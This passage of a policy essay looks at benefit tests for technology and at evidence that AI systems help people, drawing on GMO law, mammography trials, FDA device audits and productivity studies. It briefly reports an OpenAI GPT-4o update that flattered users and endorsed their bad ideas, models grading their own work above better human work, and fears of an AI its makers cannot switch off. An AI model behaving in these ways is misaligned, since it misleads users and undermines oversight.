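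Two official bodies had read the same law and the same facts in opposite ways, which is what critics mean when they call such tests arbitrary. In the same round, the ministry allowed imports of five carnations modified to change the colour of their petals. A new petal colour doesn't seem to benefit society more than animal feed does. The most likely explanation is that officials ask for less benefit when they see less danger.

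Lack of evidence is another difficulty. Casper Linnestad, an official at the ministry, said in a presentation that Norway typically has only limited information on sustainability and social benefit. Companies prepare their applications mainly for the EU, which doesn't require this information.

Norway has nevertheless kept the test. The Norwegian Public Committee on Gene Technology's *Gene technology in a sustainable future* (2023) reported that all 11 members supported assessing benefit, sustainability and ethics, although seven thought the rules as a whole created too many obstacles to useful products. Parliament kept the three criteria when it changed the rules in 2025, according to a campaign group quoted by GMWatch, a site critical of genetic modification.

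### The fourth hurdle

The European Community, the EU's forerunner, came close to adopting a general test of need around 1990. The dispute was over bovine somatotropin (BST), a hormone that drug companies had learned to manufacture and that farmers would inject into cows to make them give more milk. European law already set three hurdles for veterinary medicines: safety, quality and efficacy. Ken Collins, who chaired the European Parliament's environment committee, proposed a fourth, an assessment of a product's social and economic effects.

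Europe had reason to doubt that it needed BST, because it was already producing more milk than it could sell and had imposed quotas on farmers. *Up and Down the Pecking Order* (Dunlop, 2007) describes official studies that concluded the hormone would probably wreck the quota system.

Britain's government opposed the new test. David Curry, a junior agriculture minister, told the House of Commons that as far as he knew nobody had formulated a fourth criterion as objective as the other three, according to Hansard (1989), the official record. He argued that forecasts of BST's effect on small farms soon became subjective, because milk yields per cow had risen 27% between 1970 and 1988 without the hormone and nobody could say how much of any later change was due to it. He also said that companies would stop investing unless they knew they could sell a safe product. A spokesman for Monsanto, one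 of BST's makers, gave BioWorld the same warning.

Ron Davies, replying for the opposition, thought Curry was describing a system that didn't exist. Eleven of the Community's 12 agriculture ministers already opposed licensing BST, whatever the scientists found. Since politicians were going to consider need anyway, Davies wanted them to do it openly.

The European Commission rejected the fourth hurdle but reserved the right to overrule its scientific advisers in light of other policies. Later events supported Davies. Governments suspended BST in 1990 and kept extending the suspension, although the Community's own veterinary medicines committee had cleared it in 1991. Dunlop shows that the decision stayed the same while the official reasons for it shifted from milk surpluses to the health of cows and then to a speculative cancer risk in people.

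Trade law helps to explain the shift. The United States saw Europe's ban on hormones in beef as protection for farmers with a surplus to sell, and put tariffs on about $100 million of European goods, according to *Resources* magazine's *Implications of the hormone controversy for international food safety standards* (1991). Europe later lost the dispute at the World Trade Organization because it lacked scientific evidence. By the time Europe banned BST permanently, it had prepared a scientific defence.

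The *Council Decision of 17 December 1999* rests on painful udder infections and lameness in cows, but need still played a part. The decision notes that BST treats no illness and only increases milk production, and that European law lets farmers give animals such substances only if studies or experience show they do no harm, so a medicine with the same side effects might have been allowed.

Norway's 2017 decree relies partly on an exception in trade law for measures that protect public morals, which the WTO had accepted as a ground for Europe's ban on seal products. A government that wants to refuse a safe import because nobody needs it still has a weak case, but the case is stronger if it can show that its citizens think the product is morally wrong.

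### Justifying an algorithm before adopting it

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, has proposed something like a justification requirement for AI in government. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that rely on a person to check an algorithm's advice. The research he reviewed suggests that people do this badly, accepting the algorithm's mistakes and overruling its correct advice, while their presence reassures others that somebody is in control.

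Green would require an agency to pass two stages before it adopts an algorithm. First, the agency must show in writing that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, and produce evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. Then the public must be able to review that case, and a democratic process must approve it. If the agency can't make its case, it keeps its existing method.

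*Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), by Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan, explains why many systems might fail at the first stage. It covers software that predicts what a person will do and uses the prediction to make a decision about them, such as whether to jail a defendant before trial. Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, picked eight important examples, and found that the same seven objections applied to all eight.

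One objection is that the software often predicts the wrong thing. A tool used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to screen reports of child abuse predicts whether officials will later remove the child from home, which depends on the officials' behavior as well as the parents'. Another objection is that a good prediction needn't lead to a good decision. Even if a court knows which defendants are likely to miss a hearing, jail may not be the best response. When researchers in New York tested text-message reminders, missed hearings fell by about a fifth.

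Better software won't remove either problem, so Wang and colleagues put the burden of proof on developers and offer a list of questions for anyone who wants to challenge a system. Their argument is narrower than its title may suggest. It doesn't cover a program that checks X-rays for cancer, for example, because the cancer is either there or not.

The main weakness of both proposals is that neither requires anyone to justify the old method. Judges also predict what defendants will do, and they may be worse at it than an algorithm. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated in 2018 that an algorithm could cut pre-trial jailing in New York by up to 42% with no increase in crime. That estimate came from a simulation, which measured success by the outcomes that Wang and colleagues distrust.

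Still, a fair test would apply the same questions to the algorithm and the existing practice. Radiation law at least allows for this, since British regulations provide for reviews of existing practices as well as new ones.

American federal agencies already have to do a small part of what Green wants. Memorandum M-25-21, which replaced the White House budget office's earlier AI rules in April 2025, covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using one, an agency must write an impact assessment stating the system's purpose and expected benefit. The agency should support the expected benefit with measurements of, for example, lower costs, shorter waits or less risk to life, or with a qualitative analysis where it can't measure the benefit.

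This gives auditors something to check later, but no outside body has to agree that the benefit is large enough. The memo also left out its predecessor's instruction to compare AI with the alternatives. An agency could truthfully report that a chatbot will shorten phone queues without asking whether hiring more staff would shorten them more.

### Two conditions for superintelligence

The *Statement on Superintelligence* applies the idea to a technology that nobody has yet released. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published it in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was both broad scientific consensus that developers could build such a system safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people have signed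 the statement, including Geoffrey Hinton.

Both conditions have to hold for the ban to be lifted. Even if every expert agreed that superintelligence was safe, the public could still refuse it, perhaps because people didn't want machines to do all the work worth doing. The ban would also stay if the public wanted superintelligence but the experts didn't agree that it was safe. The statement doesn't rank the two conditions, so it doesn't strictly put wanting first, but safety alone wouldn't be enough to lift the ban.

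Public support is also different from benefit. The British minister had to find that a reactor would do more good than harm, and someone could prove that finding wrong. The public may be badly informed, but nobody can show that it is mistaken about what it wants. Supporters would say the question is meant to be about what people want, because people are entitled to a say in a technology that could change everyone's life, even if experts think they would gain from it.

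The institute's own polling shows how hard the two conditions are to separate. In its survey of 2,000 American adults, 64% thought that superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be built. That figure combines people who may want the technology very much once it is proven safe with people who don't want it even if it is safe, and a government can't tell from it how many are in each group.

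The statement also doesn't explain whose support counts or how to measure it. A vote in one country would leave out people elsewhere who would face the same danger. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked on AI in the Trump White House, complained that nobody could turn such a statement into policy. He also doubted that scientists could show superintelligence was safe unless someone was allowed to build it. This second objection is more serious because it suggests that the ban might need a research exception broad enough to defeat its purpose.

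### Benefits that nobody can foresee

A more general objection is that inventors rarely know what their inventions will be used for. After the first laser was built in 1960, people joked that it was a solution looking for a problem. Lasers now repair eyes, read barcodes and carry most of the world's internet traffic. If the inventors had needed to prove a social benefit first, they would have had little evidence to offer.

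But the first laser was confined to a laboratory and endangered almost nobody. A government can leave research alone and ask for a justification only when someone wants to impose a risk on others. Norway's committee took this approach when it unanimously recommended exempting field trials from the assessment of social benefit and ethics. In August 2025, the authorities refused to let scientists from NIBIO, a Norwegian research institute, take chopped gene-edited lettuce to a political festival. According to NIBIO, a change to the law that October made trials somewhat easier, even without the exemption.

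Governments can also approve a system for a limited time and then review the decision. Norway's act allows temporary approvals, and M-25-21 exempts small, short pilots from its main requirements. An agency that isn't sure whether software will help its caseworkers could state what improvement it expects, try the software in two offices for a year, and stop if the improvement doesn't appear.

For this to work, someone has to check the benefit when the time is up. Norway's act lets the government withdraw an approval if the risk proves greater than expected or new technology could reduce it, but it doesn't list a benefit that failed to materialise as a ground for withdrawal. Withdrawal also gets harder with time. An agency that has dismissed its caseworkers, for example, can't easily go back to them. The technology scholar David Collingridge pointed out in 1980 that a new technology is easiest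 to control when people know least about its effects, and that by the time they understand it, too much depends on it.

Limited permission therefore works well for a fraud-detection program but poorly for anything that can't be recalled. Oilseed rape that has escaped into the countryside, for example, keeps growing after its permit expires. The signatories of the *Statement on Superintelligence* fear something worse, a system that its makers can't switch off, so they want the public to say whether it wants such a system before anyone builds one.

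## What would count as evidence that an AI system does good

A government that decides early whether it wants an AI system must eventually find out whether the system does what people wanted it for. An appraiser such as NICE needs the same information, and so does a regulator that weighs benefit against risk. Only a body that certifies safety alone can leave the question to buyers.

Medical researchers have argued for decades about which studies can show that a treatment does good. They usually rank studies in an evidence hierarchy, with randomised trials near the top.

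### Why randomised trials rank highest

Suppose a hospital buys an AI program that suggests diagnoses, and patients do better when their doctor uses it. The program may be the reason, but the doctors who try new software first may also be the keenest, and their patients might have done better anyway. Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, such as a doctor's years of experience, but not for those they haven't thought of. In a large enough randomised trial, where the program is assigned by chance, the groups with and without it will be much the same in every other way, including ways nobody measured.

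Several studies found that the more coffee people drank, the more likely they were to get pancreatic cancer, but the real cause was smoking, and heavy smokers drank more coffee. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to help explain GRADE, a system that guideline writers and health technology assessment bodies use to rate how much they can trust the evidence for a treatment.

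GRADE has four ratings: high, moderate, low and very low. Randomised trials start at high and other studies of treatments start at low. Reviewers then lower the rating if the researchers ran the studies badly, if the results are imprecise or inconsistent, if the studies address a somewhat different question, or if unfavourable results seem to be missing.

Missing results can badly distort the evidence. Guyatt and colleagues describe a check on 74 antidepressant trials registered with the FDA. The FDA considered 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they had been positive. A doctor who read every published trial would have seen 48 presented as positive and three that were not. AI developers are at least as free to choose which of their test results to publish.

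A very large effect can raise the rating of a study that wasn't randomised. If a sound study suggests that something more than doubles a risk, or cuts it by more than half, reviewers consider moving the evidence up one level. A fivefold change can justify two levels. Some effects are so obvious that nobody bothers with a formal comparison, as when insulin saves a patient who would otherwise die in a diabetic emergency. AI occasionally has effects this obvious. In 2023, surgeons in California gave a brain implant to a man whose speech had become almost unintelligible. The implant uses AI to turn his attempts at speech into words, and its benefit to him is clear without a control group. Most AI products offer smaller gains, which are easy to confuse with the effects of other causes.

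Harm can be easier to establish than benefit. Guyatt and colleagues cite a study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, of whom 0.85 per 1,000 suffered a perforated bowel. The study had no comparison group and didn't need one, because bowels hardly ever perforate on their own. Likewise, a tester who gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent has found a fault without comparing the chatbot with anything. But to show that a chatbot improves people's health, somebody has to know how they would have fared without it. Some possible harms, such as increased loneliness, need a comparison too, but on the whole a safety certifier can learn more from testing a product without one than a value appraiser can.

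### What NICE asks of digital products

NICE doesn't expect a trial for every app, because trials cost money. Its *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* (2018, updated in 2022 to cover AI) sorts products into three tiers by what they do.

NICE sorts digital health products into three tiers. Tier A products save staff time or money without affecting anyone's treatment, like a program that draws up rotas. Tier B covers messaging, health diaries and general advice. Tier C products inform or drive decisions about a patient's care, or diagnose or treat a condition. In every tier, NICE asks for evidence from a British pilot, an estimate of the effect on budgets and a plan for tracking performance. It asks for studies of effectiveness only in tier C.

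An app that offers general tips on sleeping well belongs in NICE's tier B. If it gives each user personal guidance, it moves to tier C, where a real-world evaluation may be enough. If the company says the app treats insomnia, NICE wants at least one good study comparing it with current care, preferably a randomised trial. The software might be nearly identical in all three cases. The method depends on the company saying what its product is for, and makers of general-purpose models often don't say.

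NICE is less demanding about diagnosis. It accepts accuracy studies, though it warns that accuracy alone doesn't show that a test is useful. Its framework is also optional for NHS buyers.

### Six levels of evidence for a diagnostic test

Fryback and Thornbury's *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* (1991) examines the link between accuracy and usefulness. It arranges the evidence for a scan in six levels, which apply equally well to AI that reads scans.

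| Level | What researchers measure | Question about AI that reads mammograms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Technical quality | Can the software process the images reliably? |
| 2 | Diagnostic accuracy | How many cancers does it find, and how many healthy women does it flag? |
| 3 | Effect on the diagnosis | Do radiologists change their minds? |
| 4 | Effect on treatment | Do women get different care? |
| 5 | Effect on patients | Do they live longer or better? |
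| 6 | Effect on society | Is the gain worth what everyone pays for it? |

Fryback and Thornbury argued that success at each level is necessary for success at the levels above but doesn't guarantee it. In *Radiology in the era of value-based healthcare*, a group of radiology societies compares a superb MRI scan of a patient with two weeks of ordinary back pain with an average CT scan of a patient who fell off a ladder onto his head. The CT scan may well do more good, even though its image quality is worse.

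GRADE mainly rates how sure we can be that the product caused the result, while the six levels rate how close the result is to something people care about. A large randomised trial can give strong evidence that the product caused a result even if that result is trivial.

Companies often stop at level 2. *Beyond Accuracy*, a review of tests for infectious disease, says the data that manufacturers send to the FDA mostly concern technical quality and accuracy, and may not satisfy insurers deciding whether to pay for a test. Audits of AI devices already on sale have found similar gaps.

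Some arithmetic shows how much can get lost on the way up. The number of people who benefit from a more sensitive test is roughly

extra detections × share whose treatment changes × share of those who gain

Suppose an AI tool leads to detections in 1,000 extra patients. Doctors change the treatment of 20% of them, which is 200 people. If 10% of those 200 benefit from the change, 20 people are better off.

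A rival tool with 10% more extra detections would help 22 people instead of 20. A hospital that kept the original tool but acted on 40% of detections instead of 20% would help 40. A buyer who compared the two tools on accuracy alone would therefore overlook the larger gain, which comes from acting on more of the detections.

Any harm to the 180 people whose treatment changed without benefit also counts. If the new treatment seriously harmed 5% of them, or nine people, that would leave a net gain of 11, assuming each harm cancels one benefit. If it harmed 15%, or 27 people, the tool would do more harm than good, with its accuracy unchanged.

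The percentages are also hard to estimate. If 10% to 30% of patients get different treatment, and 5% to 15% of those benefit, the number who benefit could be between five and 45 in every 1,000 patients.

### The heart drugs that fixed the wrong thing

Measuring the final outcome takes time, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint instead. The FDA accepted one, amyloid clearance, when it approved aducanumab. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) of the late 1980s is the classic example of the risk in relying on surrogates.

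People who have had a heart attack often get extra heartbeats, and those who get them are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats. Many doctors reasoned that the drugs must therefore prevent deaths, and prescribed them.

CAST's organisers first gave patients the drugs and randomised only those whose extra heartbeats subsided, so every patient in the comparison had already done well on the surrogate. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died over an average of ten months, against 22 of the 725 on placebo. The organisers stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, which is about one extra death for every 21 people treated.

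The extra beats did predict death, and the drugs did suppress them. But a warning sign isn't always a cause, and a drug can have other effects. Without the placebo group, a doctor whose patient died would probably have blamed the heart disease rather than the drug.

Some surrogates are much better than this. In HIV, for example, drugs that lower the amount of virus in the blood do keep people alive. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) advises reviewers to lower their confidence by one or two levels, depending on how likely a change in the surrogate is to bring a change in what patients care about. For fractures in people with kidney failure, it suggests one level for bone density and two for calcium and phosphate in the blood, which are less directly related to fractures.

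### The Swedish mammography trial

The evidence for AI that helps to read mammograms is unusually good. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on doctors' reasoning, finds stronger evidence for AI in breast screening and colonoscopy than in the other uses it covers.

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard reading or reading with AI support. In the AI group, the program scored each woman's images from 1 to 10. One radiologist read images scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

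*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that the radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and had a 44% lower reading workload. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, then counted the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. These tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening.

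At level 2, the AI group did clearly better. Screening caught 80.5% of the cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and 98.5% of women without cancer got the all-clear in both groups.

Levels 3 and 4 are less of an obstacle here than in the invented example, because radiologists acted on what they saw and nearly every woman with a confirmed breast cancer gets treatment. It is harder to know how many of the extra women benefited from that treatment.

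At level 5, the evidence is suggestive at best. Interval cancers occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 women against 93. That is 12% fewer, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues had set out to show that AI was no more than 20% worse, and the upper limit of 18% falls just within that margin.

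The accuracy figure also makes the AI look slightly better than it is. Gommers and colleagues' 80.5% is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers, or 6.4 out of 7.95. Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused the woman any trouble. Finding one is called overdiagnosis, and it exposes her to treatment she didn't need. If all the extra cancers had been of this kind, and the rate of interval cancers had stayed at 1.76, the figure would still have risen to about 78%.

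Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, while interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, fell by only 0.21 per 1,000. That is six or seven extra detections for each interval cancer that AI may have prevented. Some of these extra cancers would have been found at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others may have been harmless, and nobody can say how many.

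The European panel thinks the benefit is real, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. But harmless cancers would probably also be small and contained. The interval cancers support the panel's view better. Women in the AI group had 38 larger or more advanced interval cancers, compared with 48 in the other group, and 43 of the more aggressive types, compared with 59. Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively, so the differences may be due to chance.

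Interval cancers are a surrogate measure for deaths from breast cancer. A trial that measured deaths would need far more women and perhaps a decade or more of follow-up.

A health service short of radiologists could reasonably adopt the program anyway. It would get about as good or better results with much less work, which is a benefit at level 6 even if no patient lives longer. But that benefit depends on how mammograms are currently read. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is usually no second reading for the program to replace.

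Results from one site may also fail to hold at another for technical reasons. *Radiology AI Deployment and Assessment Rubric (RADAR)* adds a seventh level to Fryback and Thornbury's six, which covers whether a product works in the particular hospital that wants it. Google's mammography program did well on 115,973 old mammograms from five NHS screening services. When researchers ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect anyone's care, the new images differed enough that the program had to be recalibrated, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

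### A ladder for AI outside medicine

Outside medicine, AI has no agreed equivalent of the six levels, but much of the evidence fits into four ascending levels: benchmarks, controlled tasks, randomised trials and measured results in use.

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a fixed method for marking the answers. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), whose authors mostly work for Google, describes benchmarks as a necessary start that can't establish how a model will perform in the real world. One problem is that the questions may have leaked into the model's training data. The paper cites a review of more than 760 studies testing language models in health, which found that they focused too much on accuracy and too little on safety and usefulness.

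Their remedy is to have experts and other AI models also grade the answers for usefulness. This is an improvement, but the graders are still judging text. Papakonstantinou and colleagues distinguish a system's outputs from its outcomes, meaning what happens to people after it goes into use. An excellent answer may not improve a patient's outcome, because the patient can ignore it.

At the next level of evidence, researchers give AI a realistic job and compare the result with a person's. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, uses 240 freelance projects that clients had paid for, such as animations, floor plans and small video games. Human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. At launch, the best AI agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2.

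The value of that rise to a client depends on things the index doesn't measure. Suppose a client has 100 jobs that a freelancer would do for £500 each. An AI does each job for £20, checking it takes £50 of staff time, and a freelancer redoes the failures. If 41 jobs pass, the client pays £36,500 instead of £50,000. The client needs 14 passes to break even, and at a pass rate of 2.5% would have paid nearly £56,000, more than using freelancers alone.

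The saving also depends on how well the member of staff checks the work. If they let six bad jobs through, and each costs £2,000 to put right later, the saving falls from £13,500 to £4,500.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI describes giving six recent models tasks that its own staff do and grading the results by hand. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

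Those two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks, so a buyer who relied on the index would have missed a large difference. Epoch also found that the models ranked their own output above better human work, which is a reason to be careful with AI graders.

Fable 5.2 matched professionals on about two fifths of the freelance projects but did not match Epoch's employees on any task. Both results can be right because the tests used different jobs and different standards. Many clients will accept work that a demanding employer would send back. Epoch's test also covers only one small organisation, whose staff wrote the standard and marked the work.

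Neither test shows what happens when people use AI in their own work. METR's 2025 trial is still a good example of how to measure that. Developers supplied 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well. They expected AI to save them 24% of their time, but they took 19% longer with it (plausible range 2% to 39%). The result applies only to experts working on familiar code with the tools of early 2025.

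*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026) reports on METR's attempt to repeat the trial. Developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, but neither result ruled out a small slowdown. Selection was a problem this time, because some developers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks for the same reason.

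Those missing tasks are probably ones where AI helps most, so the trial is likely to understate the benefit. Guyatt and colleagues advise reviewers to consider the direction of a bias, and not to mark a study down if the bias would only have hidden part of the effect. By that reasoning, METR's figures are stronger evidence than they appear that AI had begun to save developers time, though they are weak evidence of how much.

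The strongest evidence comes from measuring results in ordinary use. *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents who had the assistant resolved about 15% more problems an hour than expected from the trend among those still waiting for it. Novices gained most, while the most experienced agents got slightly faster but did slightly worse work.

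The company didn't choose the order at random, so under GRADE this evidence would start with a lower rating than METR's. But it comes from thousands of people dealing with real customers. An appraiser would want both kinds of study, and would have more confidence if their results matched.

### Can trials keep up with AI?

The Swedish trial began in April 2021, and its results on interval cancers came out in January 2026. By then the program had a newer version. Many language models are on sale for less than half that time.

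Old evidence can still be useful, though. Guyatt and colleagues discuss diabetes glucose monitors, which have also changed quickly. Guideline writers either leave out studies of obsolete monitors or include them and lower their confidence in the evidence, depending on whether the change is likely to affect the result. When new variants of the COVID-19 virus appeared, laboratory tests showed that some antibody drugs no longer neutralised it well. The World Health Organization's panel then advised strongly against drugs that earlier trials had supported.

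Researchers can run a similar check on software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares the version used in the Swedish trial with a later one on past mammograms. The later version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. Both versions gave it to about 45% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. Because the upgrade improved recognition only of cancers that screening already caught, it may add less for patients than the rise to 93.5% suggests.

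Some of a trial's results can also remain useful after the software changes. In the calculation about 1,000 extra detections, a new version changes the number of detections, but the share of patients whose treatment changes depends more on the hospital, and the share who benefit depends largely on the disease. An appraiser could use a slow trial to estimate those two shares, then update the number of detections with a quick test of each release. In LungIMPACT, for instance, the obstacle was the wait for a CT scan, which better software wouldn't shorten. This method would fail if the new version found a different sort of case, such as tiny cancers that matter less.

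Some trials are fast anyway. Britain's RECOVERY trial of COVID-19 treatments enrolled its first patients in March 2020 and by June had shown that dexamethasone, a steroid, saved lives. It was fast partly because hospitals recruited thousands of patients very quickly and the main outcome was death within 28 days. It would take longer than that to learn whether an AI tutor improves a child's exam results.

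AI developers can run randomised trials faster than any hospital, by sending different versions of a model to different users on the same day, but they may measure the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, after users in a trial of this kind seemed to like the new version. The update turned out to flatter people and endorse their bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had partly trained the update on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that some of its expert testers had felt something was off. OpenAI had randomised users properly, but their approval was a poor surrogate for benefit because people can like answers that don't help them.

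Timing also affects who can use the evidence. A regulator who weighs benefit against risk before release can demand benchmarks, controlled tasks and perhaps a short trial, but not results from ordinary use, which don't exist yet. A separate appraiser can wait for those results, but METR found that once people depend on a tool, they won't agree to do without it for a trial. The best time for a trial is often the start of a rollout, when a school district or health service can't supply everyone at once and could draw lots to decide who gets the tool first.

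## Products cleared for sale that brought no benefit

Most makers of medical AI never run a randomised trial, because regulators let them sell their products without one. Four research teams have measured how much evidence of benefit exists for products already on sale.

### What four audits counted

The largest count, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026), covers all the AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. The researchers searched the FDA's public summaries for clinical trial registration numbers, then looked for published results. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main measure was accuracy or another surrogate, and in three it was a process measure, such as staff efficiency. Only three trials mainly measured a patient outcome,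 such as death, serious illness or disability.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviews the FDA's summaries of 691 AI devices cleared between 1995 and July 2023. Six of the summaries, or 0.9%, described a randomised trial. The paper reports 1.6% because it counts only the 368 summaries that described a study design.

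In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021) searched for published research on 100 AI products CE-marked for sale in Europe. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) repeated the search for 173 products in a follow-up with the same main title. Both teams sorted the research by Fryback and Thornbury's six levels, in which accuracy is level 2.

| Products in the audit | With published research | With evidence beyond accuracy |
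|---|---|---|
| 1,357 AI devices, US, to December 2025 | 12, counting only papers on registered trials | 3 on patient outcomes |
| 691 AI devices, US, to July 2023 | 272 (39%) | 3 on patient outcomes |
| 100 radiology products, Europe, 2020 | 36% | 18% at level 3 or above |
| 173 radiology products, Europe, 2023 | 66% | 31% at level 3 or above |

The American figures look worse partly because the researchers counted different things. Abulibdeh and colleagues counted a paper only if it reported one of the registered trials, so they found only 12 devices with a qualifying paper. Lin and colleagues looked for any published research and found it for 272 devices in a smaller group. Abulibdeh and colleagues also linked only three of 1,059 radiology devices to a trial, but the two European teams found about 100 prospective studies between them, and about half of the products in the earlier audit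 also had FDA clearance.

A trial that starts after clearance, as FORECAST did for HeartFlow's software, wouldn't normally appear in an FDA summary. So researchers have tested at least three devices for their effect on patient outcomes, and probably many more.

The European figures, by contrast, overstate the evidence of benefit to patients. Level 3 includes any study of whether radiologists change their minds when they use the software, so a product can count towards the 31% even if nobody has tracked what happened to patients. Researchers published many more papers between the two audits, but the share at level 3 or above rose only from 22% to 24%.

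None of this shows that the products don't work. Of the 85 products in both European audits, 61% had no published research in 2020 and 19% had none in 2023. The products that gained published research in those three years were presumably just as useful before. Regulators may also see studies that companies don't publish, since EU law requires clinical evidence for a CE mark but doesn't require the file to be public.

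Van Leeuwen and colleagues argue that evidence of accuracy may be enough for a program that only takes a measurement a radiologist would otherwise take by hand, and that an expensive trial would just raise the price.

Still, a hospital can learn very little from FDA clearance alone about whether a program will help its patients. It may not learn much about safety from the public record either, since Lin and colleagues found no safety assessment results in 496 of the 691 summaries.

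Abulibdeh and colleagues want companies to run trials at several hospitals after their products are cleared, enrolling at least 2,000 people and measuring outcomes that matter to patients. That is enough people for some products but far too few for others. In the Swedish mammography trial, 1.76 of every 1,000 women in ordinary screening had an interval cancer. If a trial split 2,000 women into two equal groups, the group without AI would have about two such cancers on average, so the trial couldn't detect even a halving of the rate.

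### Marks that radiologists learned to ignore

Researchers have looked hard for a benefit from computer-aided detection (CAD), an older kind of software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for a radiologist to check. The FDA approved it in 1998 through its strictest review process for devices. In laboratory tests, it had marked a high proportion of the cancers on selected mammograms.

Few radiologists used computer-aided detection (CAD) until 2002, when Medicare began paying extra for it. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that radiologists used CAD for less than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001, and for 74% of those in Medicare by 2008. CAD cost the country more than $400 million a year.

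The first results from ordinary clinics were discouraging. At seven American centres that adopted CAD by 2002, biopsies rose from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms, but cancer detection hardly changed, going from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000. A larger follow-up, summarised in NEJM Clinician, covered 1.6 million mammograms at 90 centres. At the centres that adopted CAD, radiologists called women back after 8.9% of mammograms, up from 8.4%, and caught the same share of cancers as before.

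Lehman and colleagues then examined 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with computer-aided detection (CAD) and 87.3% without it, and found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference, so inexperience with it doesn't explain the result. Radiologists using CAD found more ductal carcinoma in situ, a very early cancer that may never spread, but no more invasive cancers.

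The software marked real cancers, but it also marked a lot of harmless tissue. In the most optimistic estimate Lehman and colleagues discuss, CAD raises detection by a fifth, finding one extra cancer in every 1,000 women. It would also put 2,000 to 4,000 marks on harmless tissue in those women, or two to four per woman. A radiologist who followed up every mark would call back almost everybody. Radiologists therefore have to dismiss nearly all the marks, and they probably dismiss some of the correct ones.

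CAD may even have done harm. Among 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without, sensitivity (the share of cancers caught) was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. One possible reason is that people look less carefully at areas the software hasn't marked. Lehman and colleagues treat this result with caution because it comes from a subgroup. Their study was also observational, so the centres that bought CAD may have differed from the others in unmeasured ways.

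The software might have been more useful in Britain, where two people normally read each mammogram, as in Sweden. In a British trial that Fiona Gilbert and colleagues reported in 2008, one reader with CAD found 198 of 227 cancers, and two readers without it found 199.

Separate American payment for CAD ended in 2017, when new billing codes came in, according to AuntMinnie's *How will 2017 coding changes affect radiology?*. That was ten years after the results from the first seven centres came out. Medicare could have asked whether CAD helped women before it raised the payment, but it went ahead on sparse evidence, so payers cannot be assumed to catch what regulators miss.

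### Cancer drugs that slowed tumours without extending lives

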